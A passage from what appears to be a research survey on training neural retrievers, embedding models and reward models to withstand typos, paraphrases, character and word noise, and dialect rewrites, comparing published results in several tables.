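The earliest evidence was a single query, "sydeny climate", which Zhuang and Zuccon examined in 2021. Typo training moved the relevant passage up to rank 127. The typo was a real user's mistake, but it was a favourable test because one of the five training generators also swaps neighbouring letters.

DL-Typo, which Zhuang and Zuccon built in 2022 from 60 real AOL queries, is a larger test. They ran the misspelled and corrected versions of each query through BM25 and six dense retrievers, then judged every passage that any system ranked in its top ten, about 64 per query.

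The table compares these real typos with the artificial ones that the same study added to the TREC DL'19 and DL'20 queries. The last three columns, calculated from the published scores, show each retriever's loss in nDCG@10 as a share of the loss for BERT with standard training.

| Retriever | DL-Typo, corrected | DL-Typo, misspelled | Loss remaining, real typos | Loss remaining, DL'19 | Loss remaining, DL'20 |
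|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 0.722 | 0.283 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT, augmentation | 0.737 | 0.408 | 75% | 60% | 53% |
| BERT, Self-Teaching | 0.725 | 0.433 | 67% | 56% | 48% |
| CharacterBERT, standard | 0.716 | 0.297 | 95% | 82% | 84% |
| CharacterBERT, augmentation | 0.713 | 0.443 | 62% | 44% | 41% |
| CharacterBERT, Self-Teaching | 0.706 | 0.473 | 53% | 40% | 30% |

Every method removed a smaller share of the loss on real typos than on artificial ones. Training the ordinary BERT retriever with augmentation removed a quarter of the loss on the real typos in DL-Typo, compared with 40% and 47% on the two artificial sets. All four retrievers trained on typos scored significantly higher on the misspelled DL-Typo queries than the two with standard training, but the four did not differ significantly from one another.

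The smaller gain may be due to the vocabulary of the queries rather than the typos themselves. AOL users wrote the DL-Typo queries, while the training queries came from Bing, so more of the misspelled words may have been rare or absent in training. Typos in such words do more damage and are harder to train against. DL-Typo also has only 60 queries, so chance could explain part of the gap.

Artificial typos do seem to predict which training method will work best on real ones. The six retrievers rank in the same order on misspelled MS MARCO queries as on DL-Typo, and so do the seven that Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas compared in 2024. One of their changes, treating all the misspelled versions of a query as correct answers, barely helped Dual Self-Teaching on MS MARCO but significantly raised its nDCG@10 on the real typos in DL-Typo, from 0.412 to 0.426. The retrained methods of Tasawong and colleagues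 are an exception to the consistent ranking, since two of them beat plain augmentation on MS MARCO but not on DL-Typo.

Scores on DL-Typo from different studies are hard to compare because the judgements cover only passages that the original seven systems retrieved. For two retrievers outside that group, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2, 20% to 30% of the top ten passages had no judgement and therefore counted as irrelevant. Later retrievers probably have the same disadvantage. The standard BERT retriever of Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas scored slightly higher than that of Zhuang and Zuccon on clean MS MARCO queries (0.331 against 0.325) but lower on the corrected DL-Typo queries (0.677 against 0.722).

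DL-Typo also contains only the kinds of typos that the training generators can produce, so it does not test spellings based on sound, missing or extra spaces, or queries with several errors. The commercial search data used to test ToRoDer was not limited in this way, and on that data fine-tuning on artificial typos worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on real ones.

Real users also change more than the spelling. For *How You Ask Matters!*, 12 people wrote two new versions of each of 600 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B and a dense retriever, accuracy on multi-step questions was 17.9% for the human rewrites and 23.0% for artificial spelling errors. The human rewrites hurt performance more than the spelling errors in three of the four systems that used this retriever. The study had only 100 rewritten questions per dataset, and none of the systems had a retriever trained on typos, but the result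 suggests that typo training addresses only part of the variation in real queries.

### From typos to other changes

CharacterBERT was trained on typos, and they reduced its performance less than that of SBERT, an ordinary BERT-type retriever. However, Hagen and colleagues report that CharacterBERT was slightly less robust than SBERT to every other kind of change.

The average scores support this only in part. On ANTIQUE, CharacterBERT's nDCG@10 fell more than SBERT's under six of the seven other changes, but by at most 0.02 more. Swapping two words, for instance, lowered CharacterBERT's score by 0.02 and left SBERT's unchanged. On TREC DL'19, CharacterBERT lost more under three changes, less under three and the same under one. In both collections it lost less than SBERT to WordNet synonyms. Typo training did not improve robustness in general, but there is little evidence that it did harm.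 The two models also differ in size, encoder and training loss, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of typo training.

Hagen and colleagues then trained on a broader mix of alterations, changing each MS MARCO training query in five ways: three kinds of typo, a swap of two words, and the removal of stopwords. This gave about 2.4 million altered queries. An automatic check removed only those that were empty or identical to the original.

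They fine-tuned CharacterBERT on these queries with the Self-Teaching loss. For E5-Mistral, they used prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the query, in place of the usual written instruction, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The table gives nDCG@10 on ANTIQUE, with each model re-ranking 1,000 passages from BM25.

| Queries | In the tuning data | CharacterBERT, before | CharacterBERT, after | E5, before | E5, after |
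|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Misspelled (average of three kinds) | yes | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Two words swapped | yes | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Stopwords removed | yes | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shortened to keywords | no | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Translated and back | no | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Paraphrased by a model | no | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
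| Nearest-word swap | no | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| WordNet swap | no | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The scores hardly moved. The largest gain was 0.02, for E5 on queries shortened to keywords. The tuning data did not include this kind of shortening, but it did include stopword removal, which is similar. CharacterBERT lost 0.02 on clean queries and about as much on misspelled ones. The results were similar when ColBERT supplied the candidates instead of BM25.

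However, the tuning did move the vectors of altered queries considerably closer to those of the originals in both models. It also reduced the typical difference in nDCG@10 between an original query and its altered version for most kinds of change, including paraphrases, which were not in the tuning data. The exceptions were keyword-style queries for both models and typos for CharacterBERT, which had already been trained on typos.

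Both findings can be true because agreement between two rankings doesn't measure their quality. Suppose the relevant passage is at rank 4 for the clean query and rank 8 for the altered one. If tuning puts it at rank 6 for both, the ranker is consistent, but users are no better off on average.

The experiment is a weak test of what broad training can do. The researchers trained only a short prefix for E5, ran the model with its numbers rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and gave it about half as much data as CharacterBERT. Both models were also among the most robust to typos to begin with. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT retriever on eight kinds of altered query, its scores on those kinds rose clearly, but this doesn't show that the gains transfer to kinds absent from the training data.

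Hagen and colleagues also tried instructing E5 to "fix typos and retrieve relevant passages". A typo lowered nDCG@10 by 0.056 with this instruction, compared with 0.050 with the standard one. None of the instructions they tried made the model much more robust than the standard one.

### From one scale of noise to another

A typo damages letters, while other errors remove or replace whole words. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared the two scales. They corrupted a share ε of the characters or words in a text and fitted the decline in a model's quality to a curve:

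quality(ε) / quality(0) = A · e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here k is the decay rate, and the constant A is the part of the quality that noise can remove. For embedding models, quality meant how well their similarity scores for sentence pairs agreed with human ratings.

Nine embedding models reacted almost identically to missing words, with k between 1.41 and 1.57, but k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70 for random wrong characters. The models kept 87% to 89% of their quality when 10% of words were missing, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were wrong. Tao and colleagues trace the difference to the tokenizer, because one wrong character changes about three tokens and one missing word changes one or two. Character errors also affect more words, since 10% wrong characters put an error in about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), whereas deleting 10% of words affects only that 10%.

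They then trained BERT-based embedding models with three kinds of training data:

- With clean sentence pairs only, k under character noise was 8.4.
- With half of the matching pairs replaced by a sentence and a copy with wrong characters, k fell to 6.2. The share of quality kept at 10% noise rose from 52% to 59%, at a small cost on clean text. This helped only against character noise.
- With a mixture of character noise, missing words and keyboard typos, k fell to 5.8, and the model also stayed robust to word-level noise.

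The mixture was thus at least as good against character noise as the narrow training, which is a reason to use it when a developer doesn't know what errors to expect. But the researchers scored these trained models on sentence similarity, not passage ranking. They ran a retrieval test only on the nine existing models, without the noise training. In that test, 10% character noise in the query left only 56% to 77% of nDCG@10, while missing words left 92% to 97%. That level of character noise is much denser than one typo per query, since it puts about three wrong letters into a 30-letter query.

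Tao and colleagues also trained general language models, again not rankers, on noisy text. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's next-token probabilities after clean and noisy text, which is zero when the probabilities are the same. At 10% noise, training on text with wrong characters lowered the average divergence from 0.30 to 0.17 under character noise, but only from 0.17 to 0.15 under word noise.

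Training on missing words gave the same two results. For language models, then, the gain appeared at the character scale whichever kind of noise the developers trained on, probably because character noise had done more damage. The comparison is loose because nine models received the character training and six the word training.

Steadier predictions were not always more accurate. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with and without character noise in the inputs, to sort news stories into four topics or judge whether a film review was positive. The table gives accuracy at three noise levels.

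| Model and task | Training | Clean | 5% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, news | Standard | 67% | 68% | 46% |
| | With noise | 68% | 65% | 59% |
| 1.5 billion, reviews | Standard | 90% | 85% | 57% |
| | With noise | 87% | 83% | 62% |
| 7 billion, news | Standard | 76% | 78% | 61% |
| | With noise | 72% | 73% | 66% |
| 7 billion, reviews | Standard | 91% | 88% | 55% |
| | With noise | 91% | 89% | 74% |

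Noise training helped in all four cases when nearly a third of the characters were wrong. At 5% noise, which is closer to ordinary typing, it lowered accuracy in three of the four. Clean accuracy fell by 3 and 4 points in two cases, although Tao and colleagues describe it as preserved. When the researchers adapted already trained language models with a small amount of extra training, those that already kept the same most likely next token for over 60% of noisy texts did not improve, while those below 50% gained 7 to 16 points on that measure.

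### Why paraphrase training seemed to transfer

Wu and colleagues reasoned that nobody can list every way a reward model's inputs will change, so they trained only on paraphrases, which are general and easy to generate. The table shows how many points of accuracy their models lost under the other changes in reWordBench.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | Paraphrases with plain labels | Paraphrases with consistency loss |
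|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 17.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

The consistency loss may be one reason the gains transfer. Adding paraphrases with plain labels reduced the drops in score in every part, and the consistency loss reduced them by about twice as much. But a consistency loss can't be enough by itself, because CharacterBERT's Self-Teaching and the tuning by Hagen and colleagues also penalised differences between clean and altered queries, and neither raised scores on other kinds of change.

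The variety of changes made to the training text may matter more. A paraphrase can alter the words, their order and the length of the text at once, so a model has to ignore many surface features to give it the same score, whereas handling a typo only requires recovering one damaged word. The mixed-noise result of Tao and colleagues fits this explanation, although their mixture contained no paraphrases.

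Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The table lists drops in accuracy from clean to altered text, which shrank partly because accuracy on clean text fell. The consistency loss raised accuracy on altered text by at most about 4 points. Hagen and colleagues likewise found smaller differences between clean and altered queries without higher scores. In both studies, the smaller drops from training on altered text transfer widely, but the gain in ranking quality on altered text is only a few points for reward models and close to zero for the two retrievers.

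The reward models also had more to gain, since they lost 9 to 22 points to the other changes before paraphrase training, while CharacterBERT and E5 were already fairly steady before tuning. A direct test would train copies of one ranker on typos, on paraphrases and on both, using each kind of training loss, and report the scores on altered text as well as the drops in score.

### Other languages and dialects

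Nearly all the evidence on typo training comes from English. Zhuang and Zuccon note that realistic typos differ by language and that their typo generators are realistic only for English. A generator that swaps letters on an English keyboard will not reproduce the errors people make when they type Chinese by sound and pick the wrong character.

Typo training may be needed more in some languages other than English. Zhao and colleagues tested general language models and found that typos reduced performance far more in Russian and Bengali than in English. The drop was also small in German and French, and tended to be larger in Arabic and Hindi. Because performance in Russian was poor despite its plentiful training text, Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope best in languages that have both a lot of data and a Latin script. In translation, typos did less harm when the misspelled text was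 English than when the model translated misspelled text from another language into English. None of these models was a ranker, and the study did not test typo training as a remedy.

*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) tested 16 embedding models on 32 datasets in 42 languages. A language model rewrote the texts during the test, changing their wording and style, their length or their language, so developers couldn't train on a fixed set of altered texts. Human raters checked a sample of the English rewrites, giving 4,800 ratings. The English datasets were more sensitive to these changes than the multilingual ones, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found for typos. The datasets and tasks also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a language's robustness to typos may be a poor guide to its robustness to rewording.

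Frank and Afli also found that a model's robustness to one kind of change only partly predicted its robustness to another. This agrees with the mixed results for CharacterBERT. A developer who wants a multilingual retriever to handle both misspelled and reworded queries would have to test the two separately in each language.

Dialects fall between typos and rewording because they change spelling, vocabulary and grammar. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well embedding models find the right match for an edited claim, such as one reworded as it spread online. Light typos lowered the mean average precision (a score that rewards ranking all relevant results high) of a small model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, by 8.2 points, and heavy typos lowered it by 13.6. Rewriting the claims in a dialect lowered it by 6.7 points for African American English, 10.0 for Jamaican Patois and 5.8 for Nigerian Pidgin.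 A much larger retriever built on Mistral lost less than 1 point with typos and at most about 2 with any dialect.

The small model was weak on both typos and dialects, but training on typos might not fix both. Random letter errors don't teach a model the vocabulary or grammar of Jamaican Patois. Training on paraphrases written in Patois would match the dialect more closely, and it would also test whether the transfer that Wu and colleagues found for reward models extends to search.
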